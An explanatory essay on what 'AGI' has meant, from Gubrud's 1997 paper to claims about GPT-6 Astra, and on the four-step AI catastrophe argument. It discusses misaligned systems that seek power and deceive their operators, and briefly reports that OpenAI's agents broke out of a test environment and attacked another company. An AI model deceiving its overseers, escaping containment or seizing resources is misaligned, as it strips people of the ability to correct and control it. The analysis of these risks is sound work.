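# Claims that AGI has already arrived, and what they show about AI catastrophe arguments

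## What "AGI" has meant and what catastrophe arguments claim

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived without causing a catastrophe, while others think AGI could end human life. Both groups may be right if they mean different things by AGI.

AGI has no agreed definition. The term roughly means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess. People disagree about how well the machine must perform, on which tasks and compared with whom, and about whether it must act on its own.

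Both opinions were voiced in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* dates two warnings to the same days. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned over the race to build machines far more capable than humans, and his colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10%.

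### From a paper on weapons to a company charter

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated armies would make peace between rival powers unstable. He used AGI to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from organising a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do the job.

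Hardly anyone noticed that use of the phrase, and other people came up with it again a few years later. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title. They had "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI, meaning software for a single kind of task, "is also real AI in its own sense" (MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains the problems with the existing label "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for the program Deep Blue, which played chess very well, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether computers have minds.

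The term began as a protest against narrow AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else's research. It was less clear how capable a general machine had to be. Goertzel at one point asked for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", in a passage quoted in jasmi.news' history of the term, *agi (disambiguation)*. The people who warn about AGI and the people who now say it has arrived took the word from the same small group. The same history records that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, endorsed it in 2011.

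OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that April, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not kept to that wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, whether systems could earn $100 billion in profits, according to jasmi.news, which cites the news site The Information. By September 2026 a fixed term had replaced that trigger, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), and Brockman was telling reporters that AGI had become more of a spiritual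 concept.

### Grading performance, generality and autonomy separately

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind including Legg, proposes replacing the single threshold for AGI with a grid that grades systems on generality and performance. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks a system can handle, including learning new skills. Performance is how it compares with people who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

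A general system earns a grade only if it reaches that standard on most tasks. On this scale, Deep Blue is exceptional but narrow. The paper placed ChatGPT, as of September 2023, at "Emerging AGI" because it wrote short essays competently but did most other things less well. OpenAI's charter definition falls much higher, near "Exceptional AGI". The framework's creators acknowledge that they did not fix a list of tasks or say what share of them a system must master, so two people could apply the framework to the same system and disagree.

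Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. They hold that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not guarantee it, since developers and users choose how to deploy a system. An expert-level system could be used only to answer people's questions. They list misalignment (discussed below) and concentration of power as risks of the fully autonomous agent.

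Other researchers reject this way of measuring AGI. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it can already do. In 2025, a group of 33 researchers proposed testing AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, using a psychological theory that divides cognition into ten domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reproduces their scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares these two approaches with DeepMind's levels and concludes that the three measure different quantities. If that is right, better measurements will not settle whether a given system is AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop the term. They doubt that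 even humans are general, and point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is poor at chess compared with computers.

### Three senses of AGI and three test cases

Three senses of "AGI" matter most for arguments about danger. In the **weak sense**, AGI is a system that is competent at most cognitive tasks posed in words or images, even if it doesn't act on its own or outperform experts. The essays that declare today's language models to be AGI use a sense close to this.

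In the **economic sense**, AGI is the ability to do most economically valuable work better than people, as in OpenAI's charter. Law, custom or cost may keep a system out of jobs it could do, so a stable labour market does not by itself prove that AI lacks this ability.

In the **strong sense**, AGI is the ability to plan and act unaided over long periods, at or above expert level, in the fields that confer power. These fields plausibly include finance, computer security, weapons research and political persuasion. Gubrud's original definition, with its self-running factories and armies, is closer to this sense than to anything a chatbot does.

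**Superintelligence**, which lies beyond all three, is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive fields. This is essentially Bostrom's definition, and he expects the greatest risks at this level.

| | Pocket calculator | Chatbot that passes professional exams but cannot finish a month-long project | System that can run a company unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sense | No | Yes, if its competence extends well beyond exams | Almost certainly |
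| Economic sense | No | No | Perhaps |
| Strong sense | No | No | In business; elsewhere unknown |
| Superintelligence | No | No | Not on this evidence |

A calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Musser uses this example in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* to show that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions.

A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much that the exam did not cover, but Mitchell warns that we can't assume the same of a machine with the same score. If the chatbot is nonetheless competent on most questions people ask it, it counts as AGI in the weak sense. It fails the economic sense because the charter requires high autonomy and because so much paid work consists of projects that last weeks or months. This verdict depends on small choices in wording, since someone who ignored the word "autonomous" and counted separate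 short tasks instead of whole jobs might reach the opposite one.

Whether an AI that runs a company counts as AGI is harder to judge than it looks, partly because companies vary so much. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed running a technology firm worth over a billion dollars as a test of AGI. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, replied that AGI had been achieved, but then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AGI has arrive, though experts remain divided*, 2026). Huxiu describes a much smaller business, a San Francisco shop managed by AI, that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months. A system that ran a large firm well without help would show that it could plan over long periods, which is the part of the strong sense of AGI that the chatbot lacks. It would not show that it could do most other people's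 jobs better than they do, or design a weapon. And it might manage the firm no better than a good human executive, in which case nobody should call it superintelligent.

Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on future warfare, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence.

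### The skeleton of a catastrophe argument

A catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced AI is likely enough to kill humanity, or to disempower it permanently, that people ought to act. Particular versions differ a good deal in their premises. Most of them share four steps:

1. People build highly capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems have aims that nobody intended.
3. Those systems gain power.
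4. People cannot correct them.

The worry about keeping advanced AI under control is older than the term AGI. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Catastrophe arguments are about what happens if the machine is not that docile.

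The second step concerns **misalignment**, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. It does not require malice or consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million. Morris and colleagues object that making profit the only target may introduce alignment risks. The system could, for example, make the money dishonestly even though its owner wanted an honest profit.

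In the third step, power can mean ordinary things such as money, computing time, passwords or influence over people. Proponents usually argue that these help with almost any aim, so systems with very different aims would have reason to seek them. A misaligned system that outperforms its operators might also deceive them, in which case the third step makes the fourth more likely.

**Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The faster it is, the less time people have to notice and respond. Gubrud, crediting the writer Vernor Vinge, already described how a fast takeoff could happen: once machines match human engineers, they can help improve themselves, and each improvement speeds up the next. Jasmine, who writes jasmi.news, thinks a very fast takeoff is improbable because AI research also needs collaboration, time and physical resources, though she says she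 holds this view weakly.

The four steps form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a 56% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 10%. Hubinger said the risk is higher than that, though he may not have reached his figure this way. A person can doubt every step and still find the total risk alarming. A critic can show that the whole chain is very unlikely by showing that any one step is.

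A catastrophe could also happen without misalignment. In the war that Gubrud feared, automated armies do exactly what rival governments order. But arguments about loss of control usually follow the four steps, and the word AGI normally appears in the first, as shorthand for "capable enough", without specifying what the system must be able to do. Morris and colleagues expect many of the extreme risks to emerge at the "Exceptional" level and above, and think that risks below "Expert" come more from what people do with the systems.

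### Equivocation

**Equivocation** is using one word in two senses in an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a landlord warns a tenant that the thaw will flood the cellar, meaning the spring thaw, when the snow on the hills melts. One mild afternoon in January, the snow in the yard melts, the cellar stays dry, and the tenant decides that the landlord was wrong. But the warning was about a different thaw. The landlord may still be wrong about the spring, but the dry cellar in January is very little evidence either way.

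People can mean different things by "AGI". *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) says that competing definitions of intelligence may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". People who use different definitions can talk past each other without either being wrong. But if one speaker says AGI has arrived and another says AGI would be catastrophic, it is a mistake to draw a conclusion from the two claims without checking that both speakers mean the same kind of system.

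## AGI as breadth: the claim that language models already qualify

People who say that AGI has arrived usually mean that language models can do many different things reasonably well. Researchers at Microsoft made a cautious version of this claim in a March 2023 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI. By October, two prominent computer scientists were making the claim much less cautiously.

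### The ENIAC comparison

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use by today's standards, but its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a wider range of uses than earlier calculating machines. People now remember it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to remember ChatGPT and its rivals in the same way, as the first AGI, despite their flaws.

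Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find five kinds of generality in these models. The models can discuss any topic that people have written about online. They perform many tasks, from summarising to customer service. They handle several kinds of input and output (modalities), such as text, images and sound. They converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two languages even when the training data contained no examples of that pair. They are also instructable, meaning they can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the user's message. For instance, a user can define "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters (such as "cold" and "warm"), and ask for more.

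Their argument depends mostly on instructability. Engineers of older systems had to foresee each task and collect data for it, whereas a user can give a language model a task its designers never imagined. On this basis, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that the models perform "competently at pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided people can pose and answer the task in words and measure the result. This is AGI in the weak sense. In 2023 they still described agents that could reliably plan and run a small online business as "likely imminent".

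Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why other people are reluctant to call language models AGI. Some distrust the tests. Some are committed to rival theories, such as the view that intelligence requires explicit symbols and rules of logic. Others want to keep intelligence special to humans or to living things, and others worry about what AGI would do to jobs and inequality. Most of these are guesses about motive, and a person with a bad motive for doubting a claim can still be right. The distrust of tests is a better reason, and they accept much of it. They point out that developers often tune a model to the exact kind of question in a professional exam.

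People sometimes cite their essay to argue that AI is less dangerous than feared, but it gives only limited support to that conclusion. They say that fixing every flaw in the models, including flaws that humans share, would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project". So they do not claim that the system people like Bostrom fear most has arrived. They also write that AGI "poses significant risks", though they then ask about who benefits, who is harmed and how to be fair, not about loss of control.

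They do offer one argument against a sudden leap to superintelligence, which they take from the researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Suppose a test asks for five-digit answers and gives a mark only when every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The skill has improved steadily, but the score makes it look as if an ability has appeared suddenly. With partial credit, the score would rise steadily too.

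This is a good reason to be suspicious of an apparent jump on a single test, but a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff. The smooth curve plots ability against model size, so it doesn't show how fast developers will move along it or whether AI systems will help them. Smoothness also somewhat weakens the essay's thesis. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say, then whether a model counts as "AGI" depends partly on where we choose to draw the line.

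### The case in Nature, premise by premise

The economist Tyler Cowen applied the word to OpenAI's model o3 in April 2025, and the most careful academic defence of the claim followed ten months later. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, answer their own question with yes. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their argument has roughly these steps:

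1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, where clear cases such as humans fix what counts as enough.
3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superintelligence.
4. Current language models perform well enough, and widely enough, by the standards that people apply to one another.
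5. The best explanation of this performance is that the models have general intelligence.

Chen and his co-authors assume that humans have general intelligence, and they present this as an assumption. Kenny Easwaran calls it the important step in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Chen and his co-authors mention the view that nobody has general intelligence, humans included, but set it aside as too remote from most debate about AI. They also think Turing would have shared their assumption. Easwaran is not convinced, because Turing proved that one machine can imitate any other computing machine, but it isn't clear that he would have said anything similar about intelligence. The dispute over whether humans have general intelligence is also why Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI.

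A person who grants the assumption will find the list of things not required hard to resist, because it consists mostly of things that people lack. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, quotes Chen's complaint that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. No person knows everything or can do every task. An octopus controls eight arms independently and humans can't, but nobody holds that against human intelligence. Chen puts the conclusion in conditional form: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

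The evidence is divided into three levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest requires a system to be literate and hold an adequate conversation. Other researchers at the same university had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to Johnson, the four hold that the best models meet the lower two levels. They do not require the top level, since very few people would meet it either.

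Some philosophers suspect that people adjust this standard to suit their conclusion. Leiter (2026), in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, put the question to readers of his philosophy blog. One replied that the models have enormous memories and vast data and energy, and that a human with the same resources ought to do at least as well. This reader compared the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming that people have achieved flight because its path resembles a bird's. The comparison has some force if the question is how cleverly a model uses its resources, but less if the question is what the model can do, since the projectile still covers the distance whether or not its motion counts as flight.

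### An oracle without aims of its own

In a passage the philosopher Will Conner quotes in the Daily Nous discussion, Chen and his co-authors make a large concession, that today's language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do". Even coding agents, which can write features and fix bugs automatically, typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But Chen and his co-authors argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They ask the reader to think of the Oracle of Delphi as a system that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. They say such a system would be intelligent even though it never started anything on its own.

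They add that people tend to conflate intelligence with autonomy because humans have both. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

Conner thinks this is much too quick. On one plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals when it meets a new situation, and adapt as it pursues them. If that view is right, a system without agency can't have general intelligence, however good its answers are. Comparing the models to an oracle doesn't refute the view, because someone who holds it would say the oracle lacks general intelligence too. Conner objects that the four have asserted the point in dispute, though he says he is no expert and doesn't claim that the models fail.

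The disagreement is partly about how to use a word, and perhaps no argument will settle it. The concession matters more for the debate about risk. If a system can be AGI without having goals or acting on its own initiative, then showing that AGI exists is little evidence for the second and third steps of a catastrophe argument, in which systems have unintended aims and gain power. The comparison to an oracle also fits the models less well than it did in February, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked another company.

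Johnson reports that Chen and his three co-authors call the present period both "remarkable and concerning". They think growing autonomy does not make a system more intelligent but does make responsible design and shared governance urgent. Bergen, one of the co-authors, worries that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, and says this gap "grows more important as the systems grow more capable". Danks, another co-author, is concerned about systems that can affect the world dramatically without a human in between. So at least two people who think AGI has already arrived also think the dangerous part may lie ahead.

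### Whether good answers prove intelligence

The last step of the argument is to infer from what the models do that they are intelligent. People judge whether someone is intelligent by conversation and problem-solving, without examining the person's brain. Chen and his co-authors think it would be unfair to require more of a machine.

In Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects with an old thought experiment about an enormous lookup table that lists every possible message and a sensible reply to each. Anyone typing to it would get good answers, but the table would not be intelligent, though the people who wrote it would be. Nobody could build such a table, because a keyboard with 100 symbols allows 10<sup>100</sup> messages of just 50 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible in practice but says this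 doesn't matter. He argues that the example still shows that good output and intelligence are different things, so a definition in terms of output must be wrong.

Chen and his co-authors could reply that they never said behaviour was the same as intelligence, only that intelligence is the best explanation of it. Maudlin answers that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including how the system came about. Shoppers can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they learn that a large team has spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, he thinks the same answers are good evidence of intelligence in an unaided human and much weaker evidence in a computer that engineers built to produce them. He would count them as better evidence even in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved.

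This seems to be a good objection to the claim that fairness requires the same standard for humans and machines. It doesn't show that the models are unintelligent, because a model too small to store its answers must produce them in some other way, which the lookup table example doesn't explain. One of Leiter's readers, who is less confident than Chen that AI has reached human level, points to research on the internal workings of language models that is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only fill in gaps between memorised examples.

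Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further than Maudlin and denies that there is any evidence to weigh. He compares computers to stage magicians, whose audience knows that they are using sleight of hand and not doing real magic, however good the trick. He argues that computers process symbols by their physical form without grasping their meaning, and that better engineering only improves the imitation. For him, real intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly describes intelligence as an inner state that involves producing and resolving doubt.

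Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered this kind of objection in advance. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it demands that a system not only pass a test but also be built in a certain way. They reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. Feser would not accept this, since he thinks no test of behaviour can distinguish intelligence from a good simulation of it. The two sides disagree about what intelligence is, so a better model would not change either side's mind.

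An argument about danger can leave much of this dispute unresolved. A commenter under Feser's post observes that a computer able to do any human job, or to develop technologies that wipe out humanity, would have enormous consequences whether its intelligence was real or simulated. By the same reasoning, the philosophical objections to the Nature comment don't show that AI is harmless, because the models may still break into computers even if Feser is right that they are not intelligent.

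### A definition that moves

Other critics accept the approach but object to how the four carry it out. The four start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to "do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They later respond to the objection that language models have no bodies. They argue that requiring a body shows an anthropocentric bias, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated well by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world mostly through text and synthesised speech.

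Daniel Story, in the Daily Nous discussion, finds this puzzling because the initial definition was about humans. If controlling a body is among the cognitive tasks that humans perform, then the alien may well be intelligent without meeting the definition of AGI. Conner similarly points out that the examples show intelligence, but the conclusion is about *general* intelligence. He adds that Hawking had a body and plans of his own, so he is a poor comparison for a brain in a vat.

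The four could reply that their definition covers only "almost all" cognitive tasks, or that moving an arm isn't a cognitive task. But the second reply depends on which tasks count as cognitive, and Feser complains that they never specify this. If "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular. He also thinks the definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as "yellow metal" is too broad to distinguish gold from pyrite.

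In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that Chen and his co-authors "slip from talking about general intelligence" to talking about AGI. Many people use AGI to mean superintelligence, and the term brings to mind the robots of science fiction. Magnus acknowledges that the four authors explicitly separate general intelligence from superintelligence, so they don't equivocate, but people who repeat their conclusion without the definitions are likely to. He also doubts that human-level intelligence is a single thing. He calls it a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

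### Reliability and uneven ability

If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, it matters which ones are missing. Gary Marcus (2023), writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, made this case against the Noema essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, about a week after the essay appeared. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had listed ways to be general but had given no definition that a system could clearly fail to meet. Marcus and Davis used a definition that Marcus had worked out the year before, after consulting Goertzel and Legg, and that treated reliability as important. They thought models were nowhere near AGI because they could not multiply five-digit numbers, keep to the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing facts. They also denied that models could competently summarise, check a claim or cross-examine a hostile witness, and they accused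 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of "an epic act of goal-post shifting".

Marcus and Davis also doubted that anyone could know the "most important parts" of AGI were in place before AGI existed. The hardest parts, such as planning with a detailed and lasting model of the world, might still need to be invented. They pointed out that people had found many unplanned uses for graphics chips and the World Wide Web, and nobody called those AGI.

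Some of the critics' examples are now badly out of date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its model of September 2026 scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. Critics can no longer base their case on arithmetic, but their general complaint about reliability has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the same model's hallucination rate at 51% on a test of knowledge, down from 92%, while OpenAI's own hallucination test gave 4.2%. The two tests obviously measure different things, but the higher rate is hard to reconcile with the reliability that people expect of an expert.

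Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's remark that a flawless system would be a superintelligence does not answer this objection, because Marcus and Davis asked for reliability, not perfection. Chen and his co-authors reply more directly that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, in the Daily Nous discussion, thinks the word "hallucination" hides a difference between human and model errors, since a model can make mistakes no human would. Another participant says that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly which topics she knows less well, and that her errors would tend to be on those topics. A model's errors are much less predictable, which makes them harder to work around than a colleague's known weaknesses.

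Freschi also raises the speed of learning, since a child learns a language from far less text or speech than a model does. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took one. This is a fair answer if AGI means present skill, but not if it means the ability to handle tasks for which there isn't a large amount of data, which is closer to what Chollet has in mind.

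Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question whether intelligence forms a single scale. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, in a pattern unlike any person's. The statistician Gary Smith gave an example in the discussion on Leiter's blog. He asked language models to draw a possum and label a given number of body parts. The models drew the animal well and added the right number of labels, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another participant suspected that this was an engineering problem that developers would probably fix within one to three years. That may be right, but it would still be very unusual for a person to be able to prove theorems and not be able to find a possum's ear.

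"A Definition of AGI", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, shows this unevenness. It scores models against a well-educated adult in ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Weighting the scores equally is a choice that affects what the total means. An employer would probably not hire someone who forgot each day's work overnight, even if that person had full marks on everything else. The equally weighted total put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI, although it might not have been able to do a month of unaided work at all. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could still accept every one of these scores, because they had said that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions and never claimed that the models would do well on all of them.

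### GPT-6 Astra and two scores on one test

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 brought the argument into the news. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the company's launch materials made no formal claim to have built AGI. Brockman made that claim in a briefing. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, he expected people to date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described AGI as, at best, a poorly defined marketing term, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026).

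Much of the dispute was about one test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI agent into simple turn-based games it has never seen, with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and that humans can solve all of them. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize published that figure and a lower one, 62.7%, on the day of the launch.

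Both figures are for the same model. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write for itself. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

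| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than extra thinking did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the same two settings on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies' models also benefit from better harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions one built by Nvidia, with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

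On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a very large improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which is unfair because Astra got that score on a different harness. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI changed several other figures in its launch post after publication, including some for rival models, so there is reason to be a little cautious about the company's own tables.

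Which score to use depends on the question. The lower one is better for comparing models from different companies, since it holds everything else constant. The higher one seems more relevant to what someone could do with Astra, because any developer can use the features behind it and a human player also remembers the previous move. One of Leiter's readers had asked what the "it" is when people ask whether an AI is intelligent, given that the lines between models and conversations are largely human conventions. That question has become a practical one with Astra, because a person who says that "it" passed the test is talking about a model together with software that manages its memory.

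The result also partly weakens the objection about slow learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to keep their advantage in this kind of efficiency. Astra was still far less efficient in money and energy. The full runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while the energy a human brain uses to play one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

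ARC Prize nonetheless refused to call Astra AGI. According to The Next Web, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its reasons are sensible. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complicated and it is seldom clear when someone has succeeded.

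Astra's results are mixed on tests that more closely resemble office work. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. These percentages don't measure the share of economic work Astra can do, and some of the failures may be trivial to correct. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, and a system that fails more than half the workflows in a test probably doesn't meet that definition. Artificial Analysis also gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced.

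The evidence from 2023 to 2026 therefore supports the weak sense of AGI and little more. Even the weak sense was doubtful for the chatbots that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind, because Marcus and Davis could name many ordinary language tasks that the models did badly. It is a reasonable description of the models of 2026, provided that "competent" allows for some strange gaps and AGI doesn't require a particular kind of inner life. OpenAI's own figures leave the economic sense unproven. There is much less evidence on the strong sense, since olympiad problems, conversations and small games don't show whether a system can pursue a plan for months in a field that confers power. Computer security is a partial exception, because OpenAI says that Astra, with its safeguards off, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected browsers, which is expert work in one such field.

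## AGI as a passing moment: the claim that its arrival changes little

If the best models of 2026 are AGI in the weak sense, then AGI has arrived and most people's lives go on much as before. Several well-known people in technology and economics think this is roughly what we should have expected. They tend to run together three claims:

1. No single date will mark the arrival of AGI.
2. Society will absorb AGI slowly.
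3. The serious dangers lie beyond AGI.

None of these claims implies another. Cars became common without any particular date, yet they changed cities a great deal. Slow absorption concerns how quickly people and firms adopt a system, not what it could do for someone who adopts it early. Someone who expects the dangers to come after AGI is still predicting dangers, and how reassuring that is depends on how much time passes between AGI and whatever comes next.

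### Altman's statements from 2024 to 2026

Altman has made all three claims. On the podcast 20VC in late 2024, he imagined that in five years technology would be improving at an astonishing rate and people would remark that "the AGI moment came and went". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, he expected "surprisingly little" change in society, though he thought the long-term changes could be radical. He did not define AGI. As an example, he said that five years earlier people would have denied that computers were going to pass the Turing test, but that computers then passed it and daily life barely changed.

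The quiet passing of the Turing test is not much evidence that AGI would also arrive quietly. A machine that passes the test can hold a conversation that sounds human, which gave few people any reason to reorganise their lives. AGI in the economic sense would give every employer a reason to act.

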